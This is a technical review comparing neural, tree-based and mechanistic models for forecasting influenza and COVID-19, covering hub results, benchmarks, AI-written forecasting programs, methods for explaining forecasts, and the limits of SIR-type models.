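The best-documented neural entry in FluSight is Influpaint, the image-generating network that Lemaitre and Lessler trained on whole influenza seasons. To make a forecast, it starts with an image in which the future weeks are random noise. It removes the noise step by step while keeping the weeks already observed, much as photo software fills in a missing corner. Lemaitre and Lessler repeat this 512 times and calculate the quantiles from the possible seasons it generates.

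| Season | Rank by absolute error | Rank by relative WIS | Outcomes inside 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 9th of 17 | 10th of 17 | 36% |
| 2023–24 | 24th of 27 | 20th of 27 | 29% |
| 2024–25 | 1st of 36 | 11th of 36 | 15% |

In 2024–25, Influpaint also ranked first by average WIS but 11th by relative WIS, which usually adjusts for weeks and places that a team skipped. The drop suggests that Influpaint skipped some of the harder forecasts, so first place overstates how well it did. Its results still show that a neural network can compete with the best live models.

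Its intervals were also much too narrow, with only 53% of outcomes falling inside the 90% intervals. This made its WIS 76% of its absolute error, compared with about 68% for the ensemble in the state forecasts that Frutos and colleagues scored that season. With the ensemble's ratio, Influpaint's WIS would have been about 11% lower. A hospital planning beds from Influpaint's upper quantiles would have run short far more often than the forecast implied.

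Lemaitre and Lessler also ran the final version of Influpaint on past seasons, using corrected data. For 2023–24, it ranked 5th of 33 by total WIS, ahead of the FluSight ensemble, which ranked 8th. The live version had ranked 24th of 27 by average WIS in the same season. Some of this improvement is real, because they had refined the network and its training data. But they had also seen the season before finishing the design, and the live teams had only the data as first reported. The retrospective ranking alone therefore doesn't show that Influpaint would have beaten the ensemble in real time.

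Another neural entry comes from One Health Trust, a research organisation, and Johns Hopkins University. According to One Health Trust's *Respiratory Illness Forecasts*, a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights to successive stretches of a series, first summarises past admissions and other inputs. N-BEATS, a network of stacked blocks without recurrence or attention, then turns the summary into a forecast.

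### The leading influenza models since 2024

Mechanistic approaches did well in 2024–25, a severe season with several peaks. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, compared its own models with the other teams' and found that PSI-PROF had the lowest average WIS, 128.6 against 140.8 for the ensemble. PSI-PROF comes from the company Predictive Science, whose PROF software fits both transmission and statistical models.

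CEPH-Rtrend, from Indiana University, had the lowest absolute error, at 187.4 admissions compared with 196.6 for the ensemble. Its COVID-19 version is based on a renewal equation, which calculates new infections from recent ones and an estimate of how many people each case infects.

These rankings differ from the one that put Influpaint first, probably because the two evaluations included different forecasts. The gaps between models are also small compared with the variation in scores. Delphi found that the standard deviation of a model's scores was often larger than their mean, so a few very bad weeks in large states can determine the ranking.

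Nearly all the models were least accurate around the peak, when their errors were about twice as large as before or after it. Some of this increase is unavoidable because WIS grows with the number of admissions, but the better models also tended to predict the downturn too early.

One of Delphi's regressions, which used recent admissions and emergency-department visits, scored about 20% better when run on the latest, corrected data instead of the first reports. That improvement is larger than the gap between PSI-PROF and the ensemble, so a retrospective model that beats live forecasts by 10% or 15% on corrected data may have no real advantage.

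CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 25, 2026* (2026) reports 41 forecasts from 32 groups. The models included Influpaint, the One Health Trust model and DeepOutbreak, from the University of Michigan's computer science department. Flusion, PSI-PROF and CEPH-Rtrend were still taking part. CDC noted that accuracy had again declined when admissions changed quickly.

By November 11, 2026, the field had grown to 36 groups and 46 forecasts. CDC's list included Flusion, PSI-PROF, CEPH-Rtrend, DeepOutbreak and the One Health Trust model, but not Influpaint. The season had barely begun, so it was too early to rank the models.

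### COVID-19 and European hubs

DeepCOVID, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, was an early neural model in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. It combined signals such as testing and mobility, and its developers submitted live forecasts from April 2020. They judged it competitive with the hub's other models, especially at short horizons.

By 2024–25, the leading individual models were not neural. According to Delphi, the best by average WIS was UMass-ar6_pooled, an autoregression, at 37.8, and only the ensemble did better, at 35.2. COVID-19 had no clear winter wave in many states that season, which favours a simple model that changes its forecasts slowly. The ranking might differ when a new variant arrives. Du and colleagues' LSTM, for instance, beat the hub's ensemble mainly when cases were growing fast.

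Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, name UMass-gbqr, which uses gradient boosting, and the COVID-19 version of CEPH-Rtrend as other strong models in the COVID-19 hub. The hub's top group therefore included statistical, tree-based and mechanistic models.

In Europe, RespiCast covers both ILI and acute respiratory infection, a broader category of illness. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* found that, over the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25, the ensemble beat both the last-value forecast and the individual models in most countries and weeks. Its prediction intervals were somewhat too narrow, and its advantage shrank in certain weeks, probably because fewer teams took part, reports came late or the data were noisier.

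Chronos-2, a pretrained model from Ansari and colleagues, used only past incidence but beat the RespiCast ensemble of mechanistic and statistical models at longer horizons. Its lead was clearest for acute respiratory infection, though the model may have benefited from corrected data.

### Forecasting programs written by AI

Aygün and colleagues at Google tested whether AI could write a better forecasting program than the hub's teams. In their system, ERA, a language model writes a program for a forecasting task, runs it on past data to get a score, and rewrites it to improve that score. ERA keeps many versions and selects which to develop further, so it can return to an older one when further changes to a newer one stop helping.

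For the 2024–25 COVID-19 season, they repeated this search for each forecasting period and chose a program by its performance over the previous six weeks. The forecasts for 52 states and territories had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble.

Aygün and colleagues also used ERA to rebuild eight of the hub's models from short public descriptions. Six of the new versions scored better than the originals. The One Health Trust network was one of the two exceptions. Aygün and colleagues point out that both of those originals had used outside data that ERA's versions lacked. ERA then combined ideas from pairs of models and tried new strategies. In all, 14 of its programs beat the ensemble and every individual team.

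If a rewrite can improve most models without changing their basic method, programming quality and choice of settings must account for much of the difference in accuracy between teams. This fits the link between experience and accuracy in FluSight and is another reason not to treat a hub ranking as a comparison of model families.

The 10% lead over the ensemble is less secure. Aygün and colleagues ran the test on data available on May 1, 2025, which probably included corrections to earlier weeks. They also tried many strategies on one season, so luck may explain why some of the 14 came out ahead. A team called Google Science AI entered a model named FluEns in FluSight in 2025–26. Live scores from entries like this would be a much better test of programs written by AI.

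### EpiCastBench

Unlike forecasting hubs, benchmarks can run many models on many datasets under the same rules. *EpiCastBench* compares 15 models on 40 public datasets from 27 regions. More than half the datasets cover COVID-19, nine cover dengue and only two cover influenza. The series range from 60 to 2,088 time steps.

The pretrained models TimesFM and Chronos-2 had the lowest typical errors at every horizon. Chronos-2 ranked best on shorter forecasts and TimesFM on the longest, which look 30 days, 12 weeks or 24 months ahead depending on the data. The two did not differ statistically significantly, but most other models were significantly worse than the best-ranked one.

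Random forests, gradient boosting, the linear model DLinear and a newer kind of small network ranked next. They were nearly as accurate as the pretrained models on short forecasts and in several cases beat the LSTM and the transformer, whose errors also varied more from one dataset to another.

The comparison with trees is not a fair test of what an LSTM or transformer can do. Every model trained from scratch used a window of 24 time steps, 50 passes through the data, a single random seed and the software's default values for everything else. Fifty passes may be too many for a series of 60 months and too few for one of 2,088 weeks, and 24 time steps cover less than half a year of weekly influenza data. Default settings often suit trees reasonably well (Flusion's trees used them too), while networks depend more on choices such as size and when to stop training. The benchmark therefore shows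 how a standard network performs without tuning, which is useful to know but gives little evidence of how a carefully built one would perform.

It also scores only single-number forecasts, so the results give no information about the quantiles that hubs require.

### Why Chronos does well in one test and badly in another

Chronos-2 did well in this benchmark, while Jafari and colleagues found that the original Chronos, without tuning, had an average error 56% higher than PatchTST's. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the original Chronos lacks the patches and direct forecasts of Chronos-2.

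The competing networks also differed. Those in the main influenza test had been trained on many seasons of ILI data, while those in EpiCastBench used default settings and often had a much shorter history. A pretrained model is most useful when the target series is too short for a network to learn the shape of an epidemic curve from it. With twenty years of data on the same disease, a specialised network can learn that shape from the data alone.

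Which models forecast best also depends on the disease. EpiCastBench found that pretrained models did best on diseases that spread through the air, such as COVID-19 and influenza, while older methods did better on the irregular outbreaks of mosquito-borne diseases. Similarly, TimeGPT's dengue forecasts in Peru were worse than repeating the last value. The pretrained models' advantage was also less consistent on short series made up mostly of zeros.

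Leakage could also have improved the pretrained models' results. All 40 datasets are public and end by May 2024, so a pretrained model's training data could have included some of them. Testing Chronos-2 on regional ILI data from the weeks after its training ended would show how much of the improvement comes from the new design.

### SpatialEpiBench and missed outbreaks

A benchmark with stricter rules produced results much less favourable to neural models. In *SpatialEpiBench*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) tested 11 neural networks that receive data from neighbouring regions, along with DLinear, ARIMA and the last-value forecast. They used nine daily and two weekly datasets, mostly from the COVID-19 period. Every eight time steps, they retrained each model on the latest 100 observations, then forecast up to four weeks ahead.

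Every method, including DLinear and ARIMA, was less accurate than the last-value forecast more than half the time, so the problem was not specific to neural models. On weekly influenza-like illness (ILI) data, none beat the last-value forecast one week ahead, and a few were slightly more accurate than it four weeks ahead.

Even during outbreaks, when cases rise quickly and repeating the last value should work poorly, almost no method beat it, and some had errors up to 12% higher. All the models forecast far too few cases during outbreaks and slightly too many at other times. In one month-long COVID-19 outbreak in Missouri, several networks predicted only a small increase, and others detected the rise only near its end.

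The short training history probably explains much of this. After Lyu and colleagues set aside a fifth of each window for validation, 80 observations remained for training. For weekly ILI, that is about a year and a half, so a network could learn from two winters at most. Flusion's trees also did badly with only a short record, and its success came from adding older data. Because Lyu and colleagues' test discards older seasons, it doesn't measure how well a network would forecast if it were trained on them.

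This also helps to explain why the last-value forecast was hard to beat here but had the highest typical error in EpiCastBench, where models could train on each series' full history and many forecasts were made further ahead. The weekly reporting cycle also matters for daily data, because repeating today's count 7, 14 or 28 days ahead matches the day of the week and so accounts for low weekend reporting.

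Lyu and colleagues then tried several additions to the networks, including calendar information, transmission equations and a training loss that ignored zeros and extreme values. Each addition helped some networks on some datasets but more often made the forecasts worse. Choosing the best combination for every network and dataset lowered the error by 9% on average, and some networks then beat the last-value forecast. The 9% figure is optimistic because a forecaster would not know the best combination in advance.

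Data from neighbouring regions helped little. To check whether a network could use them better, Lyu and colleagues gave the task to TusoAI, an AI system that, like ERA, repeatedly rewrites and tests code. TusoAI spent 24 hours developing a network on the ILI data and tried more than 250 ways of representing which regions are neighbours. The final network beat the last-value forecast on six of the 11 datasets, and it kept much of its improvement when they removed everything that used neighbouring regions.

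## Explaining the forecasts of neural and tree-based models

A health official who receives a forecast of rising admissions might ask which data drove it, why it has changed since last week, and when to distrust it. For the small autoregression with weights of 1.5 and −0.5, arithmetic largely answers all three questions. Suppose a state had 70, 80 and then 100 admissions in successive weeks. Last week the model forecast $1.5\times 80-0.5\times 70=85$, and this week it forecasts $1.5\times 100-0.5\times 80=110$. The forecast rose by 25 because the latest count went from 80 to 100, which added 30, and the count before it went from 70 to 80, which subtracted 5. Each patient missing from the latest count lowers the forecast by 1.5, so the official should distrust it when many reports are late.

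Neural networks and boosted trees need separate tools to answer the same questions about their forecasts. If a team has retrained its model, part of the change in the forecast since last week may come from the new weights. The team can measure that part by running last week's model on this week's data and comparing the result with the new model's forecast.

### Attention weights

A transformer calculates attention weights for every forecast, so inspecting them takes no extra computation. A high weight does not necessarily mean that a week is important, because the weight is only one step in the calculation. In the two-headed transformer that imitates the small autoregression, the latest week and the week before each get an average weight of about 0.5, but they contribute 150 and −40 to the forecast of 110. The averages do not show the minus sign or the difference in size, because both come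 from the output weights that the network applies after attention.

The attention weights can also change without affecting the forecast. If a state had 100 admissions in each of three weeks, any set of weights over those weeks gives the same average. In later blocks, each week's token already contains information from other weeks, so a high weight on it doesn't show that the week's own count mattered.

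Language researchers have debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions since 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. In recurrent networks trained on text, they found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of each word's importance. For many texts, they could also construct very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text after training, which doesn't show that a trained network would produce them. They also argued that attention can offer a plausible explanation even if it isn't the only one. This defence is reasonable, but a plausible explanation isn't enough for an official who wants to know what drove a forecast.

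In *Interpreting County Level COVID-19 Infection and Feature Sensitivity*, Islam, Zhu and colleagues (2022) examined the attention weights of a Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), which adds attention to an LSTM. Their network used 13 days of data to forecast the next 15 days of COVID-19 cases in 3,142 American counties. TFT's attention heads share the same values, so the network applies the average of their weights. For forecasts one day ahead, the weights peaked at seven days and one day before the present.

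The peak in the weights at seven days makes sense because case reports followed a weekly cycle. But the researchers averaged the weights over all counties and training dates, so the pattern describes the model in general and can't explain one county's forecast.

### Variable-selection weights

Among the county model's inputs known only up to the present, past cases received 34% of TFT's variable-selection weight, past deaths 16%, vaccination 8% and distance travelled 5%. But TFT multiplies each weight by the series' processed value, so a series with a high weight can still contribute little. For example, a series with a weight of 0.5 and a processed value of 0.1 contributes 0.05, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a processed value of 2 contributes 0.2.

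Islam and colleagues also measured sensitivity directly with the Morris method, which changes one input by a small amount and divides the change in the forecast by the change in the input. They averaged the absolute values of these ratios over counties and days, then multiplied by the input's standard deviation. Vaccination and the share of all cases that were recent had by far the largest effects among the inputs they compared. These two also had larger variable-selection weights than distance travelled, but the gap was much smaller.

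They overstate this result by presenting it as proof that vaccination affected COVID-19. Absolute changes don't show whether more vaccination raised or lowered the forecast. The vaccinated share was also zero until December 2020 and then rose steadily, so the network may have used it partly as a measure of time.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the forecast changes when one input changes slightly. For the small autoregression, the gradients are the weights, 1.5 and −0.5. A network's training software can calculate the gradients for all inputs in one backward pass. Gradients are well suited to estimating how far a small correction to this week's count would move the forecast.

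Gradients can mislead where a network's response flattens out. Suppose a forecast equals this week's count up to 100 and stays at 100 for any higher count. At a count of 150 the gradient is zero, even though the forecast depends entirely on that count. Integrated gradients avoid this by moving the inputs gradually from a baseline $x'$ to their actual values $x$ and averaging the gradient along the way:

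$$IG_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+s(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,ds.$$

With a baseline of zero, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first two thirds of the path and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is $150\times 2/3=100$, which is the whole forecast. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's forecast and its forecast at the baseline.

The attributions depend on the baseline. For the autoregression's forecast of 110, a baseline of zero gives attributions of 150 and −40, which explain why the forecast isn't zero. A baseline of 80 admissions in both weeks gives a forecast of 80, and the attributions of 30 and 0 explain why the forecast of 110 is higher. Last week's input window is the natural baseline for explaining a change since last week.

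### Replacing inputs

Perturbation methods replace an input's value, run the model again and treat the change in the forecast as the input's importance. Feature ablation uses a fixed value, such as zero or the input's average. Feature permutation takes the value from another example, and some versions of occlusion draw it at random.

Replacing a single week's count can create a series that never occurs. If the autoregression's latest count of 100 becomes 0, the state seems to have gone from 80 admissions to none in a week, and the model forecasts −40. A linear model applies the same weights to such inputs, but a network was not trained on anything like them and may respond erratically. The attribution then partly measures how the network behaves on unrealistic inputs.

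A realistic replacement can instead make important weeks seem unimportant. Suppose weekly admissions were 120, 144, 173 and 207. The best estimate of the third value from the weeks on either side is about 173, so replacing it barely changes the forecast. Every week in a smooth series could seem unimportant by this measure, although together they determine the forecast.

Removing a whole signal at once avoids some of this trouble. DeepCOVID's developers repeatedly removed input signals from the network, the one in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, and ranked them by how much the forecast changed. *DeepCOVIDNet* (2020) used occlusion to rank the inputs of another early network, which predicted whether a county's case growth would be low, medium or high. The paper describes the work as one of the first attempts to make a deep COVID-19 model interpretable to policymakers.

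### Shapley values

An input's effect can depend on which other inputs the model already has. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging over every order in which the inputs could become known. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ the forecast when the model knows only those in the set $S$. The Shapley value of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

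Suppose a small decision tree predicts the change in admissions. It predicts no change if last week's count was 50 or less. Above 50, it predicts +40 before New Year and −20 afterwards. Half the training examples had counts of 50 or less, and the rest were split equally between the periods before and after New Year. For a state with a high count in December, the tree predicts +40. When an input is unknown, the calculation averages the branches, weighting each by its share of the training examples.

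| Known inputs | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Count only | 10 |
| Date only | 20 |
| Both | 40 |

Learning the count adds 5 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 12.5. Learning the date adds 15 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is 22.5. The two values add up to 35, the difference between 40 and the starting value of 5.

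Exact Shapley values require a prediction for every combination of inputs, which is four predictions for two inputs but $2^{52}$, or about 4.5 quadrillion, for a 52-week window. For neural networks, researchers therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of combinations.

### When two weeks carry the same information

The formula doesn't specify how to fill in unknown inputs, and the choice matters a great deal when inputs are correlated. Suppose a state had 200 admissions last week and 204 this week, while a typical week has 100. Model A repeats this week's count and model B repeats last week's. The table gives their Shapley values under two rules for filling in an unknown count. The first rule uses 100, and the second uses the other week's known count as the best guess.

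| Model | Forecast | Fixed value: this week | Fixed value: last week | Best guess: this week | Best guess: last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 204 | 104 | 0 | 54 | 50 |
| B | 200 | 0 | 100 | 52 | 48 |

With the fixed value, the attributions are opposite even though the forecasts differ by only 2%. Each set describes its model correctly. But when counts change slowly, both models fit the training data almost equally well, so two training runs of the same network could end up closer to A or to B by chance. The forecasts would differ much more in a surge. If admissions jumped from 200 to 300, model A would forecast 300 and model B would forecast 200.

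With the best guess, the attributions nearly agree, but last week's count now has an attribution of 50 in model A, which never uses it. Correcting that count would not change model A's forecast. The fixed value is therefore better for showing how a corrected report would change a forecast, while the best guess is better for showing which data contain useful information.

A forecaster can avoid much of the ambiguity by reporting one total for the two weeks, which is 104 for model A and 100 for model B under either rule. The forecaster can also retrain the network with several random seeds and report only the attributions that stay similar.

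*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that no list of separate scores can faithfully explain how a time-series model works in general. It proposes judging explanations by whether they capture a graph of dependencies. In an epidemic, such a graph could show that last week's count affects the forecast partly through this week's count. This is more informative than separate scores, but a forecaster would need enough data to work out the graph.

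### Testing whether explanations are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Researchers rarely know the true importance of each input, as *TimeSAE* (2026) points out, so they usually test attributions by removing inputs. Comprehensiveness measures how much the forecast changes when they remove the inputs with the highest attributions, and should be high. Sufficiency measures how much it changes when they keep only those inputs, and should be low. Like perturbation methods, both tests can create series that never occur.

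*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2024) compared 11 attribution methods on five kinds of network, using electricity, road-traffic and hospital-patient data. The rankings depended on the data and the test. Integrated gradients ranked sixth on electricity, fourth on traffic and eighth on patient data. For iTransformer on electricity, this method had the best comprehensiveness and the worst sufficiency of all the methods.

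Simple feature ablation came second on all three datasets, ahead of several methods that learn which inputs to hide. The researchers' method, which combines the effects of hiding one value and hiding its whole time step, came first on electricity and traffic. The tests also hide values, so they probably favour methods that do the same.

In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested TFT's own importance scores. They divided each change in the forecast by the change when all inputs were replaced, then subtracted sufficiency from comprehensiveness. The data were electrical transformer temperatures, recorded hourly or every 15 minutes, and weather measurements.

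| Explanation | Hourly temperature | 15-minute temperature | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT's own importances | −1.48 | −0.35 | 0.42 |
| DLinear's weights | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Patch occlusion | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| IB-Forecast's own mask | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

A negative score means that keeping only TFT's top inputs changed the forecast more than removing them did. On the hourly data, keeping only those inputs changed it more than twice as much as replacing every input did. This is strong evidence against treating TFT's importances as a faithful explanation without testing them on the data at hand.

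However, a low score doesn't always mean an explanation is wrong. DLinear is a linear model, so its attributions are exact, yet it scored only 0.39 on the hourly data. Zheng and colleagues explain that influence is spread across the whole input window. No short list of inputs could reproduce such a forecast, and epidemic models that draw on many similar weeks may have the same problem.

The proposed network, IB-Forecast, selects 14% to 20% of the patches in its input, and the others cannot directly affect the forecast. It replaces each unselected patch with the seasonal pattern it has learned, set at the window's average level, which is more realistic than inserting a zero. But IB-Forecast treats the window's average level and spread as given, so the selection doesn't show how much they matter. For influenza, the current level is one of the main things an official would ask about. Learning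 a yearly pattern from a few winters could also lead to overfitting.

An attribution method that works well on average may not explain a single forecast well, and an official usually needs an explanation for one state in one week. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested an attribution method on 30 series of grocery sales. On average, ranking the inputs by attribution was clearly better than ranking them at random, but the result for an individual series could differ greatly from the average.

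Few of these tests use epidemic data. *NVExplain* (2026) includes ILI data and reports that one version of its method became less faithful on it. That version explains the network through a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the network, and the surrogate probably did not imitate it closely enough. *NVExplain* also favours smooth attribution maps because they are easier to read, but a network's dependence on past weeks need not be smooth.

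### Age groups in COVID-19 transformers

The largest set of epidemic applications comes from Judy Fox's group at the University of Virginia, which also produced the county model and *WinTSR*. The researchers used attribution to study which age groups mattered most for COVID-19 cases. In the 2022 study, Islam and colleagues trained a separate TFT for each of seven age groups. Each model received its age group's share of the county's population, along with vaccination data.

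The scaled Morris sensitivity was 0.0105 for ages 20–29, 0.0090 for ages 65–79 and 0.0000007 for ages 0–19. Yet the seven networks, each given a different age group, fitted the training data almost equally well, with losses between 0.000149 and 0.000152. Chance differences between training runs may therefore explain much of the variation in sensitivity.

Islam, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Population Age Group Sensitivity for COVID-19 Infections with Deep Learning*, repeated the experiment with eight age groups. They changed each population share by up to one percentage point in either direction, ranked the groups by sensitivity, and compared this ranking with the share of each group that had a reported infection. Ages 18–29 ranked first on both measures, with an infection rate of 18.9%, and ages 0–4 ranked last on both, with 6.4%. The study gives conflicting sensitivity ranks for ages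 5–17. The rank in its table is close to the group's infection rank, but the rank in its text is far from it.

The similar rankings are weak evidence about transmission. The sensitivities were two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the changes in the inputs. The networks also forecast poorly in the test period (December 13–27, 2021), with root-mean-square errors of 192 to 204 cases, compared with 52 to 61 in training.

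A more basic problem is that the infection rates do not measure what the networks compute. A network might forecast more cases in counties with many young adults because those counties tend to contain large cities or universities. It would then be highly sensitive to young adults' share of the population even if they were no more likely than others to catch or spread the virus.

A later study, *Interpreting Time Series Transformer Models and Sensitivity Analysis of Population Age Groups* (Islam, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), gave all eight age shares to one transformer, FEDformer, which used 14 days of data from the same 3,142 counties to forecast the next 14. The Morris method attributed 42% of the total importance to past cases and between 4.4% and 5.3% to each of the other 12 inputs. Ages 18–29 and 65–74 each received 5.3%, although the younger group accounted for 24.6% of reported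 cases in the test period and the older group for 5.1%.

When rescaled to add up to 100%, the eight age scores differ from the groups' actual shares of cases by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Giving every group 12.5% would do about as well, with an average difference of 6.5 points. Islam and colleagues report a difference of 3.5 points for the Morris method, so they presumably processed the scores further before comparing them. Changing one age share without adjusting the others also produces unrealistic data, because the age groups no longer add up to the county's whole population.

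They also used removal tests to compare eight attribution methods. The Morris method did best on average absolute error, at 6.2 for comprehensiveness and 5.9 for sufficiency. For the other seven methods, keeping only the top inputs changed the forecast more than removing them did. Some of this is unavoidable, because keeping 5% or 10% of the inputs means replacing all the rest. Still, it shows that a short list of top inputs would poorly summarize what this network uses.

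### What trees make easier

Tree-based models have two advantages. Forecasters usually give them inputs with clear meanings, such as the growth rate over the past four weeks, and software can calculate their exact Shapley values quickly. A tree's prediction depends only on the inputs it tests, and the TreeSHAP algorithm follows both branches when an input is unknown, as in the example above. Boosting adds up the trees' predictions, so their Shapley values add up too. TreeSHAP therefore doesn't need to check all of the about $2\times10^{34}$ combinations of Flusion's 114 inputs.

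Flusion has too many trees for anyone to read directly. Its main component contains 2,300 models, or 230,000 trees at the software's default of 100 trees per model.

Ray and colleagues summarised their tree-based models for January 6, 2024 by counting how often the trees split on each input. The five most used inputs were the week of the season, the population, the latest value, the forecast horizon and the time before or after Christmas. Measures of the recent level, trend and curvature ranked next, along with markers for the data source and for Puerto Rico, where influenza follows a different pattern. The markers for all other locations ranked low.

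This list is easy to understand, but correlated inputs distort it. The week of the season and the time from Christmas contain almost the same information, so the trees can use either one, and the importance is divided between them. Population also overlaps with the location markers. A tree can separate Texas from smaller states by splitting on population, so a low rank for the Texas marker doesn't mean location is unimportant. Split counts are also biased towards population, because a tree can divide it at many points but can split a yes-or-no marker only one way.

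Removing a group of related inputs and retraining gives a clearer answer. Flusion has 21 inputs that measure the recent level in slightly different ways. When Ray and colleagues left them out, the relative WIS of the main trees rose 12%, from 0.625 to 0.698. This shows that the level inputs add useful information that the remaining inputs can't fully replace, but not how the original trees used them.

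Split counts also describe the whole model, so they can't explain why the forecast for Ohio rose this week. Shapley values could, but Flusion's design complicates them. The trees predict changes on a fourth-root scale, and the contributions add up on that scale but not after conversion to admissions. Suppose the scale is just the fourth root of admissions, the latest value on it is 2, and trend and season each add 0.5. The forecast rises from $2^4=16$ to $3^4=81$ admissions. Either contribution alone would add about 23, so 19 of the extra 65 admissions come from combining them. Flusion then takes a median over 100 models, which also doesn't preserve sums.

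Tree-based models are easier to explain partly because of their inputs. If a forecaster gave a neural network the same growth rates and calendar measures, its attributions would refer to equally clear quantities, but calculating them exactly would still be much harder than for trees.

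## Mechanistic models and networks with transmission equations built in

Attributions show how a model's inputs produced its forecast, but not what would happen if people met less often. A network given mobility data has learned only which case counts tended to follow which movements. A mechanistic model can be used to calculate the effect directly, because its transmission rate $\beta$ combines how often people meet with how likely a meeting is to pass on the infection. In the earlier SIR example, with $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.25$ per day, a 30% fall in contacts would lower $\beta$ to 0.35, so early infections would double in a week instead of growing 5.8-fold.

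The average infectious period is $1/\gamma$, or four days here. The basic reproduction number $R_0=\beta/\gamma$ is the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune, and the effective reproduction number $R_t$ also accounts for immunity and changes in behaviour. Epidemiologists can compare these numbers with contact-tracing studies, whereas no outside study measures the weights of an LSTM. But the accuracy of the estimates depends on the accuracy of the equations, and the data must contain enough information to determine the parameters.

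### A French model of intensive care

*Real-time forecasting of COVID-19-related hospital strain in France* (Massey, Boennec and colleagues, 2024) describes COVIDici, a mechanistic model that forecast how many COVID-19 patients would need critical care beds. It divides people by age and vaccination status and follows them from infection to recovery, hospital or death. The chance of leaving a stage depends on how long a person has been in it, which is more realistic than the SIR model's assumption that an infected person is equally likely to recover on any day. The model estimates its parameters from daily critical care admissions. One parameter, a transmission factor, scales the spread in each region and can change from one period to the next.

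Massey and colleagues evaluated the weekly forecasts COVIDici made between January 30 and December 2, 2021, for metropolitan France and its 13 regions. The baselines were the last observed value, an autoregression with inputs selected by machine learning, and an average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight.

Two weeks ahead, COVIDici's median absolute error was significantly lower than the last value's in four of the 14 areas, but significantly higher than the ARIMA average's in five. Four weeks ahead, no baseline was significantly better in any area, and COVIDici beat at least one of them in seven. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers counted differences at the 10% level as significant and their test ignored the correlation between successive forecasts.

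COVIDici's two-week forecasts were weak because it adjusted its transmission factor only to hospital data. Patients enter critical care about two weeks after infection, so the model detected changes in transmission late. For short forecasts, extending the recent trend in occupied beds works at least as well as the model.

COVIDici's prediction intervals were far too narrow because they accounted for uncertainty about the model's parameters but not for random variation in future bed counts. As a result, at least one baseline had a significantly better median weighted interval score (WIS) in 10 of the 14 areas.

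COVIDici also made large errors at the peaks, which a median error largely hides. Massey and colleagues suggest this is partly because COVIDici projected what would happen if transmission stayed the same, so a forecast of a high peak could prompt restrictions that then made it wrong. This is plausible, but nobody can observe the epidemic that would have occurred without the restrictions. The researchers also ran a simpler test of whether the models could predict that occupancy would exceed a set share of its 2020 peak. At most thresholds, COVIDici detected these overloads four weeks ahead more often than the last value or the autoregression did. The ARIMA average did about as well as COVIDici.

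Its main advantage was therefore that it estimated current infections and $R_t$, which hospitals do not count directly, and could include planned vaccinations. However, the transmission factor combines the effects of lockdowns, voluntary caution and new variants, so a fall in it shows that the virus was spreading less easily but not which of these was responsible.

COVIDici also assumed that people who recovered stayed fully immune and that one vaccine dose immediately and permanently cut the risk of critical illness by 90%. Massey and colleagues say that a model built today would probably not assume full immunity. An official using the old equations now would greatly underestimate how many people are susceptible.

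### What the early weeks can determine

Even with the right equations, early data cannot determine all the parameters. When nearly everyone is susceptible, the SIR equation for infections reduces to

$$\frac{dI}{dt}\approx(\beta-\gamma)I,$$

so the growth of an outbreak fixes only the difference between the transmission and recovery rates. The table compares two pairs of values with the same difference.

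| | $\beta=0.4$, $\gamma=0.2$ | $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average infectious period | 5 days | 3.3 days |
| $R_0$ | 2.0 | 1.67 |
| Share of people infected at the peak | 15% | 9% |
| Share ever infected | 80% | 68% |
| Fall in contacts needed to stop growth | 50% | 40% |
| Infections four weeks after a 45% fall in contacts | Up 75% | Down 50% |

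Both versions fit the early weeks equally well, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the effect of a 45% fall in contacts and to very different estimates of peak demand for hospital beds. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) shows the same problem with three SIR models whose reproduction numbers are 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. Their curves fit the early data equally well and diverge only later.

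In an SIR model, $R_0$ equals 1 plus the growth rate times the infectious period, so a forecaster who knows the infectious period from other studies can calculate $R_0$ from the growth rate. Without that information, the forecaster has to wait for the outbreak to slow. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) found that the growth rate can be estimated quickly from data on current infections, but that the transmission rate, the recovery rate and the initial number of susceptible people take much longer to estimate. Governments usually want to know the effect of restrictions in the early weeks of an outbreak. The problem is also worse in milder outbreaks, so the effect of restrictions is harder to estimate when they work.

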